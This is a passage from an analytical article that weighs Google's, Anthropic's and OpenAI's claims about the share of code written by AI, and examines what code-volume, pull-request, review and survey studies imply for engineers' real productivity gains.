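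A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools, keeps people in the loop and refines the tools in response. Pichai has since conceded part of the criticism, accepting in July that Google needed to improve at coding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). In October, even while praising Argon, he told the podcast host Kantrowitz that there were still "pockets" of coding where the company had to do better (*Sundar Pichai*). The Decoder, citing Business Insider, adds that some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, were allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code.

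### The migration claim

The sixfold speed-up that Pichai reported alongside the 75% was for a code migration done by agents and engineers together, compared with engineers alone a year earlier. A migration moves existing software to a new language, library or system without changing its behaviour. This work suits agents unusually well because it is repetitive, the old code shows what the new code should do, and existing tests can often catch mistakes.

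The claim is about the speed of one job, so it is closer to evidence of uplift than any share of code is. But Pichai did not name the project or give its size or the number of people on it. He also did not say whether "faster" meant calendar time or hours of work. If six engineers finish in one month what one engineer would have finished in six, the project is done six times faster but takes the same amount of labour.

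The baseline is the weakest part of the claim. Google presumably did not carry out the same migration twice, so someone had to estimate how long engineers alone would have needed, perhaps from an older project of similar size. Such estimates are easy to exaggerate. The employee who described the bottlenecks to 404 Media also spoke of pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning claims that a project would have taken much longer without AI, though he was not talking about this migration in particular. Semafor called such time claims "pretty impossible to fact-check". The example may also be unrepresentative, since a chief executive with hundreds of projects to choose from will mention one that went well.

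Google has since made similar claims. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said in July that a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track" to deliver eight times faster by having a model restructure existing code, which would cut a two-year schedule to three months. Both the two years and the three months were forecasts. In October Google reported that it had used Argon to untangle six million lines of old code in Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, and had eliminated an entire category of crashes, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Google used Gemini 4 Argon to eliminate an entire category of Chrome*. This is a better claim than a speed ratio because Chromium's code and change history are public, so outside programmers can inspect the changes and see over the coming months whether the crashes return.

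## The shares reported by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's figures are easier to judge than Google's in one respect, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly forecast how much code AI would soon write. In a March 2025 interview, he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He said programmers would still specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

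Amodei was much firmer about the 90%, which he expected between June and September 2025, than about what "may" happen by March 2026. He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. The forecast was bold even if it covered only Anthropic, where Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of merged code until Claude Code launched, a month before he made it.

### Amodei's statements after the deadline

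In early September 2025, as the six months Amodei had given for his prediction ran out, Palazzolo and Drew wrote in *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* that it had not come true. Amodei disagreed, saying that month that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

This answer left the matter open, because at 70% people still write 30% of the code, three times the share they write at 90%. Amodei was right that a high share need not lead to layoffs. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) quotes him as saying that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers", who can edit that code, write the hardest 10% themselves or supervise a group of models. But his forecast was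 about code, and a critic could reject it without expecting anyone to lose a job.

In October Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, interviewed Amodei on stage. Amodei said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

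Several news articles reported the first answer without the second. The following spring, The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) also omitted the qualification. It reported that Amodei had said AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, "with a target of 100% within months", though he had mentioned something close to 100% only as a possibility.

### Redwood Research's estimate

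The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research examined the claim later in October 2025. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged across the whole company, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If one also counts all other code that was at all useful, such as scripts run only once, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

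The post's author had the wording of Amodei's March, September and October statements. He also knew that an Anthropic employee at The Curve, a conference, had claimed 90% for the whole company, and he had talked privately with other employees. He cites no internal data, so the 50% is his inference, based partly on conversations that readers can't check. He is even less sure about the figure that includes scripts, which he says is hard to measure and depends on what is counted.

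Figures that Anthropic released later suggest that 50% is about right. The company reported "more than 80%" for May 2026. If the share had risen at a constant rate from 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026, it would have been 44% in October 2025. The actual rise was surely uneven, but a company-wide share of 90% in October 2025 would be hard to reconcile with the later figure unless the share fell or the two figures covered different code.

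The author concluded that the prediction had not come true, but he objected more to how Amodei handled the miss than to the miss. Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true", partly withdrawn the claim a moment later and never clearly corrected the record. Amodei also had an incentive to make the forecast look right and AI progress look fast. The author advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on a simple factual question like this one. He argued that if Anthropic considered the share important, it should publish the number in a formal document and explain precisely how it had measured it. He suggested a system card, the report a company issues about a new model, because system cards are subject to more checks against false statements.

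He also defended Amodei on some points, saying that people often misquote the forecast by leaving out the "may" and that anyone who read the whole exchange with Benioff could come away with a nearly correct picture. He praised Amodei for making predictions at all and worried that his own post would discourage others from doing so. He wanted more forecasts about the next three to twelve months, with clear criteria for whether they came true, and preferably about something more meaningful than lines of code.

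He considered Amodei's miss moderate. He took Amodei to have meant that there was about a 65% chance AI would reach 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. He thought that his own forecast, had he written one down in full, would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, where one bit means giving twice as much probability to the actual outcome. Even someone certain that the deadline would be missed would have beaten Amodei's forecast by only about 1.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.35).

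In the post, the author also guessed, without offering any measurement, that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader objected that, for merged code, this would mean code quality at Anthropic had dropped sharply, and said he would be surprised by a gain of less than fourfold. But well-written code can still have little value. The author mentions web interfaces for viewing experiment results, which staff might now build far more often simply because they are easy to build.

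### Claims of 100% in January 2026

Three months later, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that Claude had written 100% of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that, all written entirely by Claude. For the rest of Anthropic, he put the share at "pretty much 100%".

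Cherny can speak with authority about his own code. But he created the tool, knows better than almost anyone how to get good results from it, and works on a product whose team has strong reasons to use it for everything. His claim about the rest of the company conflicts with the range of 70% to 90% that an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan the same month. That range is the better guide to the company, although it is as wide as the one Amodei gave in September and also has no stated unit.

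In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei said that some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code themselves. He also predicted that the industry might be only six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, which would mean between July 2026 and January 2027. The share of code written by AI can't show whether this new prediction comes true, because the prediction covers the whole job, including work other than writing code.

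### The measured figure for May 2026

Anthropic first published a figure with a stated counting rule in June 2026, when it reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic explains in a footnote that this is the share of lines merged to production (the live product or system) that it can attribute to Claude. It regards the figure as conservative because its attribution system misses some lines that Claude wrote, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code and other files that no person wrote by hand.

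Together these effects could plausibly make the reported share ten percentage points too low. Suppose that, of 100 merged lines, the system credits 80 to Claude and misses another four that Claude wrote, while conventional code generators produced seven. Claude then wrote 84 of the 93 lines that a person or an AI had to write, or about 90%. Anthropic has not published the size of either effect, so nobody outside the company can make this correction with real numbers.

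Anthropic's figures for code volume support the idea that people typed much less than the remaining 20%. Its engineers were each merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged per day in 2024 (0.2 × 8). Engineers who mostly direct an agent are unlikely to type more code than they did before they had one. Either Claude's share was well above 80%, or much of the remainder was output from code generators and lines that the system failed to credit to Claude.

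The footnote does not mention other choices that could raise the figure. Anthropic does not say there whether a line still counts as Claude's after an engineer corrects it. It publishes a rule for such cases on its customers' dashboard, but has not said that it applies this rule to its own figure. The description "conservative" is therefore based only on the two effects that Anthropic names, and may not be true of the measurement as a whole.

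The leaders' higher estimate of 90% or more also covers scripts and experimental code. Engineers have little reason to write a script by hand if it will run once and nobody will review it, so Claude probably writes a larger share of such code than of production code. This matches the Redwood author's guess from eight months earlier. Amodei gave Benioff a different qualification. He said that the share varied between teams, and he did not mention scripts in that exchange.

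The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) uses the larger number in its headline, although the source document gives both. The article correctly reports 80% for production code and 90% as the leaders' estimate for all code.

### The stock-market filing

Anthropic gave a newer figure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In the filing, dated 26 October, Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). An amended version of the filing has the same figure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

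A company has strong reasons to be careful in such a filing, because investors can sue over material falsehoods. But Infobae points out that Anthropic does not define "contribution" in the filing. The word could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If it means a set of changes, and a set counts when Claude wrote even one line of it, then Claude could have made 90% of contributions while writing less than 80% of the lines. The company also did not disclose how much of Claude's code reaches production without a person editing it. It warned investors that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

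The Redwood author had asked for a number both official and precise. So far, Anthropic has published a precise number on its website in June and an official one, without a definition, in October. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% over those four months is probably real, since Anthropic released better models in between, but some of it may come from a change in what the company counted.

By September the share was so close to 100% that it could rise only slightly, even if Anthropic came to rely on AI much more. Between January and September 2026 it went from somewhere between 70% and 90% to above 90%. Over the same months, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices that customers pay, grew more than 250-fold, Business Standard reports.

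### Whether the prediction came true

Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code he meant, and for Anthropic also on which code one counts.

| Code counted | 90% by September 2025? | When AI reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Probably | By October 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Possibly | Unclear, perhaps late 2025 |
| All merged code at Anthropic | No, about half | By September 2026, perhaps some months earlier |
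| All professional code | No | No sign of it by late 2026 |

The fairest test of the narrow reading is all merged code at Anthropic, because most people think of a programmer's output as the code they get merged. By that test, the prediction failed at its deadline and came true about a year late, or less if the corrected share for May 2026 was already around 90%, as it may have been. The Redwood author had expected the 90% to take nine to fifteen months from March 2025 (December 2025 to June 2026) instead of three to six. He was closer than Amodei, but judging by the published figures, he may also have been slightly too optimistic.

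Amodei expected a 90% share in about four and a half months, and it took about eighteen, so he overestimated the speed fourfold. But he was right about where Anthropic was heading, and few companies in early 2025 foresaw anything close to that share.

His original words fit the broad reading better, because he spoke of a "world" in which AI writes 90% of the code. He narrowed this to Anthropic and some of its partners only after the deadline. On the broad reading he was plainly wrong. Google's share was only about half in October 2025. Microsoft had given a lower figure in April 2025, and according to Nolan, Benioff's own company, Salesforce, has given a figure similar to Microsoft's. The average across all professional programmers can hardly have been higher than the share at the companies that sell these tools. Google had reached 75% by April 2026. Nobody has counted all professional code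 since then, and labels on public commits are too incomplete to settle the question.

The forecast for March 2026 is harder to score, because a statement about what "may" happen is compatible with nearly any outcome. By then, AI was writing essentially all of the code for Cherny and some of his colleagues. The spokesperson's range for January and the measured figure for May suggest that it was not doing so for Anthropic as a whole.

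### OpenAI

OpenAI's public figure is about 80%, and the company has said much less than Anthropic about where it comes from. In January 2026, an OpenAI researcher who posts on X under the pseudonym roon wrote that AI produced 100% of his code. Like Cherny's claim, this covers one enthusiastic person. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the first company-wide figure at the end of April, when he said at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code.

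Brockman added that it was "hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. The Next Web considered whether his figure meant that AI writes 80% of the lines OpenAI's engineers commit, or that it plays some part in 80% of the coding work, for instance by drafting code that a person then revises. The article favoured the second meaning because of Brockman's remark. The remark could also mean that OpenAI had no exact count, since a company that records whether an AI or a person wrote each merged line would know roughly what percentage was not written by AI.

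A few weeks earlier, in early April, he had used the same number for a different measure, telling the *Big Technology* podcast that in December 2025 AI models had gone from being able to do about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%. That is an estimate of what the models can do, which does not determine how much code they write. A model that can do 80% of a company's engineering tasks might write less than 80% of its code if engineers hand it only half of the tasks, or 95% if the tasks it can't do need very little code.

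Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Strategy Head in India Reveals Codex Writes 80% of Company’s Code* (2026) reports that Pragya Misra, OpenAI's head of strategy in India, told company founders in May 2026 that "almost 80% of code at OpenAI is written using Codex", the company's coding agent. According to the headline, Codex writes the code, but Misra's phrase "written using" would also cover code that an engineer wrote with some help from Codex. She credited Codex for the speed of OpenAI's product releases, but did not give the unit or period for her figure. It may repeat Brockman's figure, so it adds little independent support.

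OpenAI publishes detailed data on how its staff use Codex. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from inside and outside the company and found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses the agent. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. One can't derive a share of merged code from these usage figures, because lawyers merge little or no code and a researcher's tokens include explanations, failed attempts and scripts that nobody keeps.

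OpenAI's staff are also unusual users of Codex. The Next Web noted in its report on the paper that only about 17% of organisations and under 1% of individuals outside the company used it. The Next Web also noted that the paper does not address whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex, and that no independent party had verified the data.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how it counted the 80%, or to have updated the number since May 2026. The similarity to Anthropic's "more than 80%" for the same month is therefore no evidence that the two companies had automated their coding to the same degree. OpenAI could probably produce a comparable figure easily, because it already logs what Codex writes and would only have to match those logs against the code its engineers merge.

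## Code volume and productivity

Code volume seems to come closer to measuring how much more engineers get done, which even an exact share of AI-written code would not show. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

### The eightfold figure

The opening of the same document uses a different baseline, comparing code shipped per engineer each quarter with the amount "from 2021-2025" and giving the same eightfold increase. The two statements can't both be exact, because lines merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, which makes the five-year average higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the 2024 level, the five-year average would be 1.1 times that level, and an eightfold rise over 2024 would be about a 7.3-fold rise over the average. The difference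 is small, and 2024 is the better baseline because it comes just before the climb.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, who analysed the figure in detail, reports that output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. He treats the figure as a mean over active contributors, a group that includes everyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months. A mean may not describe the typical engineer. In a team of ten who all used to merge the same amount of code, the mean would rise eightfold if nine merged three times as much as before and one merged 53 times as much.

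Anthropic thinks the figure almost certainly overstates productivity because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It adds that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, so its engineers have less reason to pad their code than engineers who have a target to meet. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, sees no reason to doubt that Anthropic's programmers write a lot more code, but he questions the measure. He retells an old and possibly apocryphal story in which IBM counted lines to prove that it contributed more than Microsoft to their joint projects, while Microsoft took more pride in the code it had refactored (restructured without changing what it does). *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) makes the same point with the example of an engineer who replaces 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clean ones. The change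 improves the program, but counting lines would make it look like a loss.

### Amdahl's law for one engineer

Amdahl's law applies to a single engineer as well as to a whole company. If coding took up a fraction *f* of the engineer's time before AI, and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*). For example, an engineer might spend 30% of the week coding and the rest on design, meetings, review and waiting for tests. If AI removes all the time spent on 90% of the coding, coding takes 3% of the original week, so *k* is 10 and the speed-up is 1 / (0.70 + 0.03), or about 1.37.

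That calculation leaves out any time spent checking the AI's work. If checking takes up half of the 27% of the week that AI saved, coding and checking together take 16.5% of the old week. The speed-up is then 1 / 0.865, or 1.16, although AI still writes 90% of the code.

Time savings on tasks that people hand to AI are estimates of *k*, or something close to it, so they are a poor guide to the overall speed-up. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. METR warns that the time savings probably overstate total uplift, because the records leave out work done without AI. The analysis also estimates how long an experienced engineer would take by hand, but people specialise and would have done their usual tasks faster than that engineer.

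The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, in which each finished piece of work needs as much code and as much of everything else as before. On that assumption, the engineer in the first example finishes 1.37 times as much work and merges 1.37 times as much code. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could merge only 1.43 times as much (1 / 0.70). For code volume to rise eightfold with a fixed mix, coding would have had to fill at least 87.5% of the working week before AI, which is hard to believe of engineers who also review, plan and debug. So the mix at Anthropic has almost certainly changed, and engineers there merge far more code for every hour they spend on other things.

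### What happens when the mix changes

Engineers may be writing longer code for the same features, adding features that used to take too much work, or choosing projects that need a lot of code and little else. Writing longer code for the same features doesn't raise productivity, but the other two changes do, and the eightfold code volume then implies a larger gain than Amdahl's law would allow.

Kwa tried to work out how much larger for Anthropic's researchers. His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If code volume rises by a factor *M* and nothing else about the work changes, output rises by

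*U* = *M*<sup>β</sup>

where β is the fraction of time that went into coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be a half, which gives √8, or 2.83. Amdahl's law with the same half and an eightfold gain in coding speed would give only 1.78, because it does not let people move towards work that uses a lot of cheap code. The result depends heavily on β. With the 30% of the earlier example, it is 1.87.

Kwa's estimate depends little on how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and large when one can easily replace the other. Kwa varied it from 0.5 to 2, and his estimate moved only from 2.75 to 2.91. At 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their time to other work and would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. At 2,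 they would spend 83% of their time coding, and coding 4.8 times as fast would be enough. The estimate barely changes because the larger speedup applies to a smaller share of their time. At zero, the eightfold rise would be impossible, since researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double the amount of code they produce. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

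All these numbers depend on the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is as useful as a similar line in 2024. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, ten developers wrote more lines per completed task when they could use AI, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. Kwa himself calls the central value, 1.83, "sketchy". If AI pads Anthropic's code by that much, the real rise is 4.4-fold, and his estimate drops to about 2. He doubts that padding explains much more. AI already wrote most of the code when volume was 2.5 times the old level, and he has heard that later models are not much wordier, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 should be mostly real. Even if the entire first 2.5-fold rise were padding, a 3.2-fold rise would remain, and its square root is about 1.8.

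Besides the problem of padding, Kwa's models assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way advances research most, though he concedes that they may write extra code because it has become fun. His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, and he notes that others at METR disagree. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, his figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. The analysis makes a good case that writing eight times as much code is compatible with a gain of about two or three times, but it cannot establish that the gain is that large, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the extra lines do.

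### A company that set out to double its output

Outside the AI companies, researchers have been able to follow individual developers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) stud
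ies 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests and the usage logs of two AI coding tools.

The company roughly met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early users were already far more productive before they had the tools. The preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its former level at April 2026 levels of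 use. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with accumulated use.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with developers who have not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, because they treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a general time trend. That is a reasonable defence, but developers who get more done for other reasons also accumulate more AI-written code, so some of the apparent benefit of greater use may be productivity driving use.

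Developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the company's announced target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He et al. acknowledge that none of these checks measures what the added code accomplishes, and longer pull requests could partly reflect wordier code.

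Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. An AI company may have even better conditions, with newer code and earlier access to models. Still, although AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests at the company studied, the best estimate is that it raised pull requests per developer by a factor of about 1.5.

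### From lines of code to released software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain remains at later stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. Comparing them with developers in the same year would have been less reliable, because many who appear not to use AI may use it privately. They measured the effect by comparing how the two developers' output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

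Relative to the original number of commits, autocomplete added 36%, agents that work alongside the developer added another 109%, and agents that work on their own added 34%. The total, about 180%, is the paper's headline figure. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool at each stage of production.

| What a developer produces | Output relative to the level before AI |
|---|---|
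| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code, the unit in Anthropic's eightfold figure, grew far more than any other measure. They rose seventeenfold, while the number of releases, the versions of a program that developers package for users, rose 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. The estimates for autocomplete fit an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for human effort. By their formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if human effort there stayed the same. Agents did better than the model predicted at the middle stages,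 presumably because they also prepare commits and pull requests.

This elasticity is well below the range of 0.5 to 2 in which Kwa's estimate barely changes, though his elasticity is slightly different because it compares coding with all other research work. With an elasticity of 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would have to code about 114 times as fast as before to explain the eightfold volume, and they would spend only 3.5% of their time on coding. Kwa takes this as a reason to reject so low a value, but it could equally be a reason to suspect that many of the extra lines are worth little.

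The comparison of stages has weaknesses. Most developers had published no releases before adopting AI, so the estimate for releases rests on a much smaller group than the estimate for commits. The percentages are also averages over individuals, and the tools had larger effects on people who had previously done little. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. Release counts also don't measure how much each release contains, so a team that still publishes monthly but makes twice as many improvements each time would show no increase.

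Measuring how much people use new software avoids that last problem, at least for apps. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat, though it should have risen if many of the additional apps were useful. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps on Google's Play Store were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

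Demirer and colleagues suggest that the additional apps may be poor, or that users may not have the time and attention to find them, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. Neither explanation applies easily to an AI company, where much of the code is for colleagues or experiments and doesn't need to compete in an app store. The fall from commits to releases is more relevant there, because engineers at an AI company also have to review and test what they write.

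### Review as the new bottleneck

At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company handled the increase partly with more human review but mostly by leaving review to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

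The total number of commented reviews still rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39), despite that smaller share, because there were so many more pull requests. The number of reviewers grew by a similar proportion, and the median reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews per month as before. Each person therefore did about the same amount of careful review, and reviewers handled most of their extra load by approving changes without comment. AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size.

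Automated review has not eased engineers' workload everywhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined 24 interviews with 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company. Developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This correlation could hide a benefit, because developers with the longest queues may be more likely to use AI. Developers found it more useful when the company gave people time for review, when authors checked more before submitting, and when reviewers concentrated on what mattered most.

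The open-source projects of AI developers show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations on GitHub. Among pull requests without visible AI involvement, about 80% were formally reviewed by someone other than the author, and that share hardly changed after agents arrived. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors probably account for it. Public repositories may also differ from the private code these companies use to build their models.

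Anthropic reports the same bottleneck, which is the most direct reason to expect the company's speed-up to fall well short of eightfold. Eight times as much code would need about eight times as much reading if engineers read it as carefully as before. An engineer who used to spend 10% of the week on review would have to spend 80%. Engineers can avoid this only by reading less closely or by leaving more of the reading to AI, and how safe that is depends on the quality of the code.

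### The quality of the extra code

Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. On whether it works, Anthropic reports that its staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, so it may have missed errors that Claude tends to overlook.

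The claim about readability has weaker support. According to Anthropic, many of its staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now roughly at parity, though not all agree. The company expects it to be better than human code within the year. The staff know the code well, but they work for the company that sells the model, and Anthropic has published no blind comparison or count of later repairs to support these views.

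If each line of code is as likely as before to cause an incident, eight times as many lines will cause eight times as many incidents. Claude's automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If it catches the same share of new bugs, there would still be about 5.3 times as many incidents as before. This calculation is pessimistic, because padding, tests and internal tools seldom bring down a website. Even so, a company that merges so much more code needs each line to be considerably safer than before to keep incidents from increasing.

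The figure of a third also comes from a test on bugs the company already knew about. Anthropic does not say how many harmless changes the reviewer would have flagged, and engineers who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them. But the engineers who wrote and checked the code had missed these bugs, so catching even a third is a real improvement.

He and colleagues found no decline in quality at their company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After opening an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were doing more work in general, not just more repairs. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weak evidence about whether code that works today will be hard to change in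 two years. The company may also have labelled mainly safer changes as AI-authored.

### Work that nobody would have done before

Some of the extra code may be valuable even if it does not help engineers finish their old tasks sooner. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026. The company says that repairing other people's bugs is slow and painstaking, and that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. A study that timed only the tasks engineers would have done anyway would not count these fixes, even though users benefit from them.

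The value of the fixes is hard to express as a gain in productivity. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic had not assigned anyone to it, which suggests that the company considered the fixes worth less than four years of work. They were presumably worth at least the time the engineer spent supervising Claude. Kwa uses similar reasoning to set a minimum value for the conveniences that he and his colleagues now build, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. If AI makes such a job up to 25 times as fast and a sensible person chooses to spend an hour on it, that hour must be worth as much as an hour of ordinary work, so the job is worth at least a twenty-fifth of what the time saved would suggest.

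A twenty-fifth of four years is about two months, so the range of plausible values for a job like these fixes is very wide. The fixes are probably nearer the top of that range than a diagram would be, because Anthropic can point to a thousandfold fall in one class of errors, a result that does not depend on counting code. The company has published no such result for most of the extra code in the eightfold figure.

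## Surveys of engineers and researchers inside the companies

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%.

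Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples included dashboards, documentation and experiments that would have taken too much effort by hand. Since Claude was involved in 59% of their work, this additional work made up roughly 16% of the total (0.27 × 0.59).

Anthropic describes the change over the year as a two- to threefold increase, referring to the gain from AI, which rose from 20% to 50%. Someone who goes from 1.2 times to 1.5 times what they could do without AI gets 25% more done than a year before. Anthropic also says that the 50% roughly matches a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer, which came when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But many of those engineers had already been using earlier AI tools, so the survey figure to compare with the 67% is probably closer to 25%.

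The 50% is also less exact than it looks because of the answer options in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study. Respondents could say that they got less done, about the same, or more. Gains were divided into bands of 20 percentage points up to 100%, with one option for anything higher. To calculate an average, Anthropic had to assign a number to the 14% of respondents who reported gains above 100%. If it used 110% and their gains really averaged 300%, the true mean was about 77%. The options could also have inflated small gains. Six were for a gain and one was for a loss, and people who are unsure often choose an option near the middle, which here was a gain of 20% to 60%.

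### Heavy use with little full delegation

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. They could still use Claude in most of their work, because Anthropic's question about use covered any work that involved it. For example, an engineer with ten tasks in a week might have Claude explain unfamiliar code for two, find bugs in two and draft the code for two more. If the engineer checks and corrects nearly all of this, and would trust Claude to do only one task alone, then Claude is involved in 60% of the tasks but the engineer can fully delegate only 10%.

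The most common daily uses of Claude were debugging (55% of respondents), understanding existing code (42%) and building new features (37%). An engineer who asks Claude what a piece of code does is using it but has not handed over a task.

In the interviews, staff said they delegated work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation for themselves. They often did small jobs too, because giving Claude the background could take longer than doing the work.

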